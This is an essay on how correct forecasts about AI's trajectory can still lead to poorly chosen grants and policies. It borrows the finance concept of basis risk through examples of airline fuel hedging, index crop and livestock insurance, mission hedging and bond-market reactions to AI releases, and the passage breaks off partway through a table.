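# When correct views about AI's trajectory still lead to badly chosen interventions

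## Forecasts about AI and the choices made from them

People who fund projects, found organisations or write laws about artificial intelligence (AI) usually start from a *macro belief*, a claim about the overall course of the technology. One example is that developers will keep using more computing power to train their models. Another is that AI systems will act as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. An *intervention* is a grant, organisation, research programme, rule or investment that someone chooses because of a macro belief. Even if the belief is right, the intervention can do little good or cause harm. Investors face a similar problem called basis risk, the risk that a position does not track what its holder wanted it to track.

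Dylan Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, describes how he misjudged AI's trajectory. In 2015 he went as a journalist to a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He associated the movement with malaria nets and campaigns for farm animals, but most of his conversations there were about the risks of AI. He left fearing that speculation about a technology that did not exist would distract the movement from the world's poorest people, and said so in an article for the news site Vox. He now thinks the people he criticised were right to expect that AI would improve quickly and matter a great deal.

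Some of the forecasts Matthews cites are specific enough to check. Leopold Aschenbrenner projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and Matthews says the actual figure is on course for $650–700 billion. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford predicted what would happen in AI during 2025 very accurately, except that they expected AI companies to earn much less than they did. Matthews picked these forecasts because they went well, but he also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation in the same style went badly.

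Matthews also writes that the people who took AI seriously "were able to do incredibly impactful work because of that". He names Chris Olah, who more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, and co-founded the AI company Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who shapes the personality of Anthropic's model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety group Redwood Research. Matthews now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, a large backer of AI safety work, so he has a stake in this claim that he does not have in admitting his own mistake.

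Readers who commented on the essay mostly disputed this further step rather than the forecasts. One long-time sceptic called the point about AI's trajectory a huge update, but asked what the safety movement had changed. The sceptic argued that films had spread the idea of dangerous machines decades earlier, and that companies have their own reasons to study how their models work, because customers do not want a black box. A defender replied that the movement had helped to build better-staffed government safety institutes, outside evaluators and programmes that train new researchers. Another reader pointed out that these were all intermediate steps, while the sceptic had asked about the eventual benefit. The defender accepted this, but said that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could yet have prevented one.

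A *theory of change* is the chain of causes through which an intervention's backers expect it to produce its benefit. The backers of a training programme might expect the grant to pay for courses, graduates to join evaluation groups, the evaluators to find dangerous behaviour before a model's release, and the developer to fix it. Counting graduates checks the first link or two of this chain, but not whether developers fix anything.

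*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the intervention. If somebody else would have founded the same evaluation group three years later, the founder's counterfactual impact is three years of that group's work, plus or minus any later effects of the early start. That impact can still be large. Nobody can observe the world without the intervention, so estimates of counterfactual impact have to rely on indirect evidence.

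The comments contain a small example of such evidence. If customer demand alone drove interpretability research, companies selling similar products should do similar amounts of it. One commenter offered a rough citation count and expected Anthropic and Google DeepMind to rank above OpenAI, and OpenAI far above everyone else, on almost any definition of the field. Such a wide gap suggests that the convictions of the people inside a company matter as well as its market. It doesn't show whether the research makes anyone safer, which the sceptic also doubted.

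### Belief, choice and outcome

Much of this disagreement comes from using "right" for different things. A belief about AI's trajectory is right if AI develops the way its holder expected. A choice is good if it was better than the other available uses of the same money or effort, given what the person could know at the time. An outcome is good if the world ends up better than it would have been otherwise. A good choice can still lead to a bad outcome through bad luck, such as when a sensible grant fails because the lead researcher falls ill. A careless grant can also succeed through good luck, such as when a rival project collapses.

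Belief and choice can come apart too, which gives four combinations.

| | Good choice | Bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Right belief** | Shlegeris took advanced AI seriously and founded Redwood Research, which pioneered ways of controlling AI systems that their operators cannot fully trust. | People who feared advanced AI took key jobs at the companies building it and sped it up, if their critics are correct. |
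| **Wrong belief** | A donor in 2015 thought AI risk fanciful and paid for malaria nets. | Matthews in 2015 also thought it fanciful, and published an article warning the movement about its interest in AI. |

The donor's mistake about AI did little harm, because a net protects a child from malaria in much the same way whether AI advances quickly or slowly. The Redwood entry is less certain because it depends on a commenter's judgement that the control research was useful and that others would not soon have done it. The sceptic thought that anyone trying to sell a reliable AI product would have had reason to do similar work. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj criticises the people who joined AI companies, but admits that we don't know what would have happened otherwise.

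### How well the macro beliefs have held up

The general direction of AI has been easier to predict than critics in 2015 supposed. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Clara Collier (2026) reviewed an essay that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, before ChatGPT, about what 2026 would look like, and called its predictions "frighteningly accurate". Three of the main beliefs can be tracked with numerical series. All three series have moved as the believers expected, but each gives only rough guidance for choosing a project.

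*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Trends in AI*, a set of statistics from the research group Epoch AI, reports that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. A longer Epoch AI series, which starts in 2010 and includes other kinds of model, shows training compute growing 4.4-fold a year, mostly because of higher spending.

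Anyone who expected compute to keep growing was right, but "compute" covers quantities that grow at very different speeds. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 5-fold. Over three years, the first grows roughly 16-fold and the second 125-fold. A rule for the largest training runs and an investment in chip factories can both start from the belief that compute will grow, but they depend on different growth rates. Neither rate measures what a trained model can do.

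The second belief is that AI agents will manage longer and longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a *time horizon*, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR hires skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take; for some tasks it relies on estimates. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

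*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* log *t* − *a*))

The numbers *a* and *b* describe the agent. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* equals one half, which happens when *b* log *t* = *a*. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent usually finishes much sooner.

METR (2026) found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. At the seven-month rate, the horizon would have reached a 40-hour working week, a little over four doublings later, in early 2028. Models had reached that length by November 2026, when METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human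 Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks of about a work week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR changed its set of tasks along the way, so the comparison is approximate, but people who extrapolated the old trend correctly expected growth and underestimated its speed.

How reliable these figures are depends on what they are used for. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Equal multiples of task length also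 don't represent equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a computer can check, and METR warns that real jobs are messier. The November update included some work that calls for judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how AI performs inside two companies. At an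 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Those ratios concern an extrapolation, not METR's direct measurements, but a founder who plans to hand a week of ordinary office work to an agent should take them seriously.

The broadest of these beliefs is that AI will become more capable at all kinds of tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that feature had been gaining 6 points a year. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) places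 that score above the earlier trend.

A model's score on an overall capability index does not show which tasks it does well. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split the index by subject and found that Astra, then the overall leader, trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software, 164 to 167. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee.

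### When a case counts

It is easy to point at a disappointing project and conclude that its backers were right about AI and wrong about what to do. For the charge to stick, four things have to be true:

1. The macro belief was right.
2. The backers chose the intervention because of that belief.
3. A better option was available to them.
4. They could have foreseen the mismatch between the trend and the intervention.

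Many alleged cases fail at least one of these conditions. In some, nobody knows yet whether the belief is correct. Matthews says he would once have dismissed forecasts of 30% annual economic growth but now treats them with extreme scepticism. He still does not think such growth is the most likely outcome. A project that is worthwhile only if the economy grows that fast may turn out to be a mistake, but nobody can yet call it a mistake made from a correct belief.

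The motive for an intervention is harder to establish than it looks. The sceptic in the comments observed that the Australian government's statements about its planned AI safety institute focused mostly on deepfake pornography and jobs. If the institute ended up doing little about catastrophic risk, the government would not have misused a correct forecast of very powerful AI, because, on the sceptic's reading, no such forecast was behind its decision. An advocacy group that lobbied for the institute because of that forecast would be a more plausible example of such misuse.

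A critic who says an intervention was badly chosen needs to name a better one and estimate its value under the same beliefs about AI's trajectory. The sceptic suggested that the effective altruism movement would have done more good by staying with malaria nets and farm animals. Another commenter objected that nets look much worse if AI kills everyone within a few years. A third replied that a net lasts only about three years, so its direct effect does not need a long future. The response was that the usual estimates of a net's benefit assume the child lives a full life, with decades of higher income. So even the standard safe alternative loses some of its value under the more extreme beliefs about AI, and a critic who ignores this is judging AI projects and nets under different assumptions about the future.

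Hindsight most distorts judgments about whether a bad outcome was foreseeable. A founder might have expected in late 2024 that reasoning models would keep improving, and therefore built a company around an assistant that books travel. The models did improve, but according to 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation, they became much better at mathematics, logic and coding without becoming able to book a flight. A senior staff member at an AI company told 80,000 Hours that ability spreading from easily checked subjects to other work had been one plausible route to very rapid progress. Because this had not happened, the staff member had lengthened their own *timelines*, meaning their estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability. If people inside the companies thought the question was open, the founder's decision was reasonable even though it turned out badly. It would have been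 unreasonable if the founder had already watched reasoning models fail at bookings and invested anyway.

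## What basis risk is and how finance measures it

The founder of the travel-booking company expected AI's skill at booking trips to track its skill at reasoning. Traders make the same kind of bet when they *hedge*, which means taking a position that should gain if something else they own loses value or something they need becomes more expensive. A mismatch is easier to see in finance, where both sides of a hedge usually have a price.

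Take an airline that will need jet fuel in three months and worries that the price will rise. There is little trading in jet fuel futures, so the airline buys crude oil futures. A futures contract fixes a price today for delivery on a later date. If oil becomes more expensive, the contracts gain value and the airline can spend the gain on fuel. The *basis* is the difference between the two prices:

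basis = *S* − *F*

*S* is the spot price, which is what jet fuel costs for immediate delivery, and *F* is the price of the crude oil contract.

Suppose jet fuel costs $100 a barrel and crude oil futures cost $80, so the basis is $20. The airline buys one barrel of futures for each barrel of fuel it will need. If both prices rise by $15, the airline pays $15 more for fuel, makes $15 on the futures, and still pays $100 overall. But suppose several refineries shut down, and jet fuel rises to $115 while crude futures fall to $75 because refiners are buying less crude. The basis doubles to $40. The airline pays $15 more for fuel and loses $5 on the futures, so each barrel costs it $120. Although it correctly predicted that fuel would become more expensive, it pays $5 more per barrel than it would have without the hedge.

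In both cases the airline pays the original futures price of $80 plus whatever the basis turns out to be. It has exchanged uncertainty about the price of fuel for uncertainty about the basis, which is usually smaller but can be larger.

The refinery shutdown illustrates a mismatch of grade, because crude oil and jet fuel are different products. Timing can also be mismatched, since the airline burns fuel every day while the contract expires on a single date. Location can be mismatched too. If the contract is for oil delivered in Oklahoma and the planes refuel in Singapore, a shortage in Singapore raises the airline's costs but not the value of its contracts.

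### How much risk a hedge removes

The airline can choose how many barrels of futures to buy for each barrel of fuel. Call this number *h*. If the fuel price changes by Δ*S* and the futures price by Δ*F*, the airline's cost changes by Δ*S* − *h*Δ*F*. The variance of that change, a standard measure of how uncertain it is, equals

σS² + *h*²σF² − 2*h*ρσSσF

Here σS and σF are the standard deviations of the two price changes, or roughly their typical sizes, and ρ is the correlation between them. A correlation of 1 means that the two always move together in proportion, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship between them. The last term is the benefit of the hedge and grows in proportion to *h*. The middle term is the extra noise that the contracts bring with them, and it grows with the square of *h*, so at some point buying more does harm. Setting the derivative with respect to *h* to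 zero gives the minimum-variance hedge ratio:

*h* = ρσS / σF

Substituting this value into the variance gives σS²(1 − ρ²). Even the best-sized hedge therefore leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original variance, or √(1 − ρ²) of the original standard deviation.

| Correlation | Variance left | Standard deviation left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 98% |

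Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves 44% of the standard deviation, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves about 87%. To halve the standard deviation, the airline needs a correlation of about 0.87.

A hedge that is too big can also add risk. Once *h* is more than twice the best value, the airline would be better off with no hedge. Suppose the typical change is $12 for fuel and $10 for crude, with a correlation of only 0.3. The best hedge is then 0.36 barrels of futures per barrel of fuel. An airline that instead buys one barrel of futures per barrel of fuel raises its typical surprise from $12 to about $13.

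The formula relies on a correlation estimated from past prices, which may not hold when refineries shut down. It also gives a surprise the same weight in a good year as in a terrible one, which is perhaps acceptable for an airline but not for a family that depends on one harvest.

### Insurance that pays on an index

Ordinary crop insurance pays for each farmer's own loss, so someone has to inspect the field, which costs too much when the policy is small. *Index insurance* pays when an outside measurement crosses a set level, such as rainfall at a weather station or the greenness of vegetation in satellite images. This removes the need for inspections, and a farmer can't increase the payout by neglecting the crop. But if insects destroy the harvest in a year of good rainfall, a farmer insured on rainfall gets nothing.

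Farmers have bought much less of this insurance than its promoters expected. In trials in two Indian states, only 5–10% of households bought any, although the great majority named rainfall as their most important risk. The most cautious farmers seemed the least interested. Other economists had suggested that farmers did not understand or trust the product, or lacked the cash. Clarke (2011) argued in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance* that even a well-informed farmer might refuse it.

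The argument depends on four possible outcomes:

| | Index triggers a payout | No payout |
|---|---|---|
| **Farmer suffers a loss** | Loses the crop and the premium, receives the payout | Loses the crop and the premium |
| **Farmer suffers no loss** | Loses the premium, receives the payout | Loses the premium |

A farmer who loses the crop and receives no payout is worse off than if they had not bought index insurance, because they have also paid the premium. The insurance therefore makes the worst possible outcome worse. Someone who cares only about avoiding that outcome should buy none of it, but should buy full cover from an insurer that reliably pays for actual losses. Clarke showed that, under common assumptions, if the premium is higher than the average payout, demand among less extreme buyers first rises and then falls as caution increases.

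Clarke also analysed maize policies sold in 31 subdistricts of an unnamed developing country. The data paired 261 harvests with the payouts the policies would have made, and Clarke sorted these pairs into 20 groups from the worst harvests to the best. Five of the 13 harvests in the worst group would have brought no payout. The average payout in that group was 52.0% of the maximum, only 1.75 times the average of 29.7% across all harvests. If the premium is more than 1.75 times the overall average payout, farmers pay in more than they get back on average even in the worst harvests, so no risk-averse farmer should buy the policy. Seven unsubsidised policies in India were estimated to cost 1.75 to 5.26 times their average payout.

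In Clarke's adjusted data, the correlation between payouts and harvests had a magnitude of about 0.14. At that correlation, the hedging formula implies that 99% of the standard deviation remains after hedging. This could explain the Indian trials only if the Indian policies matched harvests about as poorly as the policies in Clarke's data did. Clarke states this condition but did not test it.

A policy with less basis risk isn't always better, though. In Clarke's model, farmers choose only how much cover to buy. Lichtenberg and Iglesias let farmers choose the trigger level too, as crop insurance programmes in the US, Canada and Europe do, and showed that the best choice can involve more basis risk. They suggest that risk-averse farmers prefer policies aimed at catastrophes. These may pay nothing in a moderately bad year, but can pay more in a disastrous one for the same premium.

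#### Livestock in northern Kenya

Clarke's data covered average harvests in each subdistrict, not individual farms. Researchers measured basis risk more directly using a livestock policy that went on sale in the Marsabit region of northern Kenya in 2010. The policy uses satellite images of vegetation to predict what share of the animals in an area will die, and pays when the prediction is high enough. Its designers had fitted this index to records of household herd losses to keep basis risk low. Because the index and the losses are in the same units, the researchers could compare them for each household over eight half-year seasons.

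Jensen, Barrett and Mude (2016), in *Index insurance quality and basis risk*, found that the index insurance they studied removed an average of 63% of the risk from heavy losses shared across an area, such as those in a drought. But households still carried 69% of their total risk from heavy losses, mostly because of events that affect one herd but not its neighbours. A better index can predict an area's average losses more accurately, but no area-wide index can cover losses that only one household suffers.

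An earlier version of the study, *Basis Risk and the Welfare Gains from Index Insurance* (Jensen, Barrett and Mude, 2014), also tested the policy by its effect on variance. At the full commercial price, full cover increased the variance of herd survival by 4.7% on average, so an analyst using the airline's measure would have rejected it. But the policy made very bad seasons less extreme, which matters more to a herder. In simulations, the median household was willing to pay more than the commercial price. The same researchers warn that without measurements like these, promoters of index insurance might "inadvertently peddle lottery tickets under an insurance label".

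#### The 2016 drought in Malawi

Governments buy index insurance too. African Risk Capacity, an insurer set up under the African Union, sold Malawi a drought policy for the 2015/16 growing season. ActionAid's *The wrong model for resilience* puts the premium at $5 million, and Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance 'too little, too late' for Malawi drought, report finds* puts it at $4.7 million. The insurer's model uses satellite rainfall data and assumptions about what farmers grow to estimate how many people a drought affects. In April 2016 the government declared a national emergency, but the model's estimate was much lower than the government's, so the policy paid nothing.

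African Risk Capacity (2016) then investigated and found that the satellite data agreed with rainfall measurements on the ground and that the model had worked as designed. The problem was the model's assumption that farmers grew maize that takes 120–140 days to ripen. Household surveys showed that many had switched to a variety that takes 90 days, and the season's rain had come at particularly bad times for it. After correcting the crop assumption, the insurer amended the policy, and in November it announced a payout of about $8.1 million.

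The insurer maintains that its model is sound and that Malawi's case shows the need to check the information each country supplies. ActionAid blames the model, the data and the process, and notes that 6.7 million people were short of food and needed help on time. The payout came to about $1.20 for each of them. Even if the insurer is right about its model, a government can't rely on its insurer to rewrite a policy after the drought. But the scheme did not always fail. AllAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group Issue $11.2 Million* (2024) reports another drought payout to Malawi eight years later.

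No analysis of past rainfall would have revealed this mismatch. The rain data were accurate, but the relationship between rain and hunger had changed when farmers switched seed.

### Assets that are supposed to follow AI progress

Some donors have considered hedging against AI. *Mission hedging* means holding assets that gain value when the problem a donor wants to solve gets bigger, so that the donor has more money when money does the most good. A donor worried about climate change might hold shares in oil companies. A donor to AI safety research might hold shares in AI companies, on the theory that each dollar of research is worth more if AI advances quickly.

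The researcher Michael Dickens modelled this choice in 2022. In his model, a donor sells a little of an existing investment and can put the money into either a hedge, such as a basket of AI companies, or the diversified portfolio with the best return for its risk. The main version assumes that an extra dollar becomes more valuable in proportion to AI progress. The donor can also borrow to enlarge either investment.

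The result depends mostly on how closely the hedge follows AI progress, which Dickens had to estimate from poor substitutes. Across many industries, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns averaged about 0.2. Progress on AI benchmarks had a correlation of 0.17 with an index of semiconductor companies and 0.15 with the S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies. With two other measures, based on the size of AI models, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.52 for the semiconductor index and 0.20 and 0.50 for the S&P 500. Some of these figures are based on ten years of data or less. Dickens took 0.2 as realistic for a simple hedge and 0.5 as the maximum for a carefully built one. At 0.2, movements in the hedge account for 4% of the variance in AI progress.

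Dickens also had to estimate how much the rate of AI progress varies, and his estimates ranged from about 4% to 20% a year. He compared the hedge with a portfolio of global stocks and bonds, which he assumed had no correlation with AI progress. If progress varies by 20%, the hedge is the better choice when its correlation with AI progress is at least 0.25. That threshold rises to 0.3 if progress varies by 15%, and to 0.5 if it varies by 10%. Below 10%, the hedge is the worse choice at any plausible correlation. It is also worse, even under optimistic assumptions, if the donor can buy shares chosen for traits that have earned higher returns in the past.

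The hedge does badly because the donor gives up so much expected return to hold it. A diversified portfolio is less risky than the AI shares, so the donor can borrow to enlarge it until the risk is equal, and then expect a higher return. If that return is five percentage points higher, the hedge has to beat its own average by five points to break even. Dickens compares this with a bakery that has a 10% profit margin and whose only cost is wheat. A 5% rise in the price of wheat wipes out about half of the bakery's profit, so it has a lot to gain from a hedge. A 5% change in AI progress affects the value of a donor's money much less.

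Dickens was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not put more money into mission hedging. He described his assumption about the value of money as a weak point without strong justification. He also said that investors who can't borrow should probably do some mission hedging, and that buying AI shares might help AI companies advance faster. His data end before ChatGPT, when AI was a small part of what companies like Google did, so the correlations could be higher now.

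A donor might also buy AI shares because they think the market underestimates AI, which is closer to the thinking behind Leopold Aschenbrenner's investment fund, Situational Awareness. Dickens regards this as ordinary profit-seeking, but it can be a much stronger reason to buy. AI shares would need to beat the stock market by just one percentage point a year to be a better choice than the global portfolio, even with a correlation of 0.2 and progress that varies by only 10%.

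### Interest rates or share prices

AI shares may not be the asset that best tracks expectations about AI. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that investors should look at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. The paper considers *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI could make people very rich or kill everyone, and according to the paper, real interest rates should rise in either case.

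A standard equation from economics shows why:

*r* = δ + *x* + θ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, δ is people's ordinary impatience, *x* is the yearly chance that everybody dies, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how much people dislike having far more to spend in some years than in others. If people expect to be much richer later, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If they expect to be dead, they have no reason to save. Less saving and more borrowing raise the interest rate.

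*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) tests the link between expected growth and real interest rates, using inflation-protected bonds and professional forecasts from 89 countries. When growth forecasts rose, real rates rose too, with an average θ of 0.53. The paper defines transformative AI that goes well as AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year. Taken literally, the estimate implies that a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 percentage points to real rates, but this extrapolates far beyond the forecasts used in the estimate.

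Real interest rates also have considerable basis risk. In these tests, changes in expected growth never explained more than 10% of the variance in rates. Even at 10%, the correlation is only about 0.32, which leaves 95% of the standard deviation to other causes. Chow and colleagues reply that transformative AI would be a large enough shock to outweigh all other influences on rates. In 2023, they argued that low rates on 30- to 50-year bonds meant either that transformative AI was decades away or that markets were badly wrong about it. An investor who thought the markets were wrong could bet on rates rising.

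They consider share prices harder to interpret, because hope of rapid growth pushes prices up while fear of extinction pushes them down. Even if AI goes well, shareholders may not get the profits, because a company may have promised to give them away or a government may take the company over. The winner might also be a private company outside every stock index. Faster growth also raises the interest rate that investors use to work out what future profits are worth today. If θ is above 1, this effect is larger than the growth in profits, and average share prices fall. The estimate of 0.53 would mean that prices rise, but a study of British mortgages that the economists also cite implies a θ of about 10.

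#### Objections to the interest rate argument

Some economists doubt that faster growth must raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly gives people more of what they already buy, extra money will be worth less to them in the future. But if it creates new things worth buying, such as treatments for diseases that are now incurable, people have good reason to keep saving.

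The effect of growth on interest rates also depends on who gets richer. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. In the model, the gains can go mostly to people who own shares. The people who buy safe bonds may be workers who save more because their labour is losing value.

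The link with extinction is also debatable. People who think the world may end could still plan for the case where it doesn't, since that is the only case in which their savings matter. Chow and colleagues point to evidence that people save more when they expect to live longer, such as a study of Malawi after a new AIDS treatment became available. But that evidence concerns individual deaths, and someone who expects only their own death may still want to leave money to their children.

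#### What bond markets have done

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026) examines what happens to US government bonds when a major AI model comes out. It uses 30 release dates for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. If the interest rate argument is right and the releases made investors expect more from AI, long-term bond yields should have risen.

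Instead they fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To see whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates and adjusted for having tested many bonds at once. For the 15 trading days on either side of a release, a result this strong would occur by chance about 4% of the time. For 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, which is weak evidence.

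They then split the releases by whether forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus came to expect general AI sooner or later. Yields fell clearly after the 17 releases in the "sooner" group but did not change significantly after the 13 in the "later" group. Neither the S&P 500 nor shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA showed a lasting response to either kind of release. So bond yields seem to carry information about AI that share prices don't, as Chow and colleagues argued, but they moved in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts.

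The fall has several possible explanations. In a simple version of the theory, each release would need to have lowered expected yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points of growth or 3 points of risk, which is implausibly large. Maresca's model would explain the fall without such a change in beliefs, as would a model by Ricardo Caballero in which AI makes wealthy people richer and they save most of the gains. A third group of economists suggests that AI-driven growth makes the US government more likely to repay its debts, but the price of insurance against a US default barely moved around the releases, which counts against that idea. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but that the data can't show which explanation is correct.

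Policymakers also disagree about which direction AI will push interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has raised his estimate of the long-run interest rate because he expects higher productivity. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks AI will hold down inflation and so allow lower rates.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, looked at the long-run real rate directly. They took four daily estimates of it and added up the changes in the three days around each of 26 AI releases. The long-run rate rose by an average of 1.16 percentage points from its low in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025, but it fell by a total of 0.28 points in the days around AI releases. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise and Federal Reserve meetings for none of it, so most of the rise remains unexplained. Almost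 all the release dates come from Andrews and Farboodi's list, so this is only partly independent support for their result. Investors may also have learned about AI on other days.

An investor who bet in 2020 that AI would push up interest rates would probably have made money by 2025. But most of the rise in rates came between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT did not appear until the end of November 2022. The profit would have come mainly from something other than AI, so the investor would have had little reason to expect the same bet to pay off when AI next advanced.

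## Applying basis risk to grants, organisations and policies

The investor who bet on interest rates profited mainly from something other than AI. The reverse can also happen, when AI advances just as a funder expected but the grant they made because of that belief does no good. In both cases, the trend and the position are less closely linked than they appeared. The definition in the American Academy of Actuaries' *Basis Risk* does not require a market, so the idea can be extended to grants, organisations and policies, though only by analogy.

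Basis risk is closely related to mission hedging, an idea in philanthropy that Roth Tran's *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019) named and was the first to model formally. Mission hedging concerns how a foundation invests its endowment, while basis risk in a grant concerns what happens after the foundation spends the money.

Writers on AI governance also use the term "basis risk", but in its ordinary insurance sense. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) discusses insurance against AI failures and warns about index policies. It cites the 2024 CrowdStrike incident, when a faulty security software update crashed computers around the world and the triggers in such policies did not match the losses.

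### What takes the place of the hedge

Suppose a foundation believes that companies will hand much of their programming to AI agents. It worries that the agents will damage important systems without anyone noticing, so it pays a team to build a free tool that records what agents do and flags suspicious actions. The parts of the airline's hedge then have rough counterparts:

| | Airline | Foundation |
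|---|---|---|
| **Exposure** | The cost of jet fuel | The damage that agents will do |
| **Instrument** | Crude oil futures | The grant for the tool |
| **Payout** | The gain on the futures | The damage that the tool prevents and nobody else would have |
| **Strength of the link** | The correlation between fuel and crude prices | Fit |

*Fit* is how far an intervention's benefit depends on, and rises with, the predicted trend. The fit is good if the tool prevents more damage as agents spread. If agents spread but work in a way the tool can't record, the damage rises and the benefit doesn't.

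A single number can hide a lot here. *NatPar* (2026), a framework for modelling disaster insurance, defines basis risk as

*B* = *Y* − *P*

where *Y* is the loss and *P* is the payout. It recommends studying the whole distribution of *B* instead of a correlation or an average shortfall. For the foundation, *Y* is the damage that agents would do without the tool and *P* is the part that the tool prevents. Suppose agents cause 100 incidents and the tool stops 95 of them. That sounds excellent, but if those 95 would have cost $10,000 each and the other five cost $10 million each, the tool has prevented less than 2% of the damage.

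Some basis risk is worth accepting. According to *Risk glossary*, a reference page for finance professionals, traders usually take it on deliberately because a less exact hedge is cheaper. A foundation can reasonably accept it too when a perfectly matched grant would cost ten times as much.

### Five kinds of mismatch

*The measure drifts from what matters.* People often cannot observe the thing they care about, so they measure something else as a *proxy*. The tool might flag agents that change an unusual number of files, because early agents that did so were the ones that broke things. If later agents can do serious damage by editing one line, the tool will miss them. Malawi's insurer had this problem when farmers changed their seed, which changed the harvest they could expect from the same rainfall.

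*The trend arrives in another form.* The team might build a tool that records typed commands, and agents might then spread by clicking through ordinary screens as a person would. In that case the foundation was right about agents, as the airline was right that fuel would become more expensive, but it funded a tool made for agents that type commands.

*The date or the path is wrong.* If companies choose their monitoring systems in 2027 and the tool is ready in 2029, few will switch to it. Being early can be just as bad. A trader whose futures fall in value has to put up more cash and may run out before prices recover, even if the forecast was right. Similarly, a team with two years of funding may break up a year before anyone needs its tool.

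*The plan needs others to act.* Companies must install the tool, engineers must read its alerts, and a manager must be willing to switch off a useful agent. The evaluator John Mayne calls such a set of conditions a "causal package". *Lost Causal* (Lynn, Stachowiak and Coffman, 2021) explains that each cause in the package is necessary but none is enough alone. The charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship advises people to name who acts at every step of a theory of change, and to treat a government introducing a regulation and enforcing it as separate steps. Nobody has a duty to read the foundation's alerts, whereas the people an airline depends on are legally required to pay what they owe on a futures contract.

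*The intervention pushes the trend the wrong way.* Some companies might give agents access to their most important systems only once the tool makes it seem safe. If the extra access leads to more damage than the tool prevents, the foundation has worsened the problem it was worried about. This mismatch can make a grant harmful, while the others can only reduce its benefit to zero.

One failure can involve several of these mismatches. A company may ignore the tool because it came late, and the tool may have been late because the team had to rebuild it for a new form of agent.

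### Why fit can matter more than confidence

The foundation could estimate the fit of its grant by listing what has to go right if agents do spread. Each of these invented figures assumes that the conditions above it have already come true:

| If agents spread | Chance |
|---|---|
| They work in a form that the tool can record | 0.6 |
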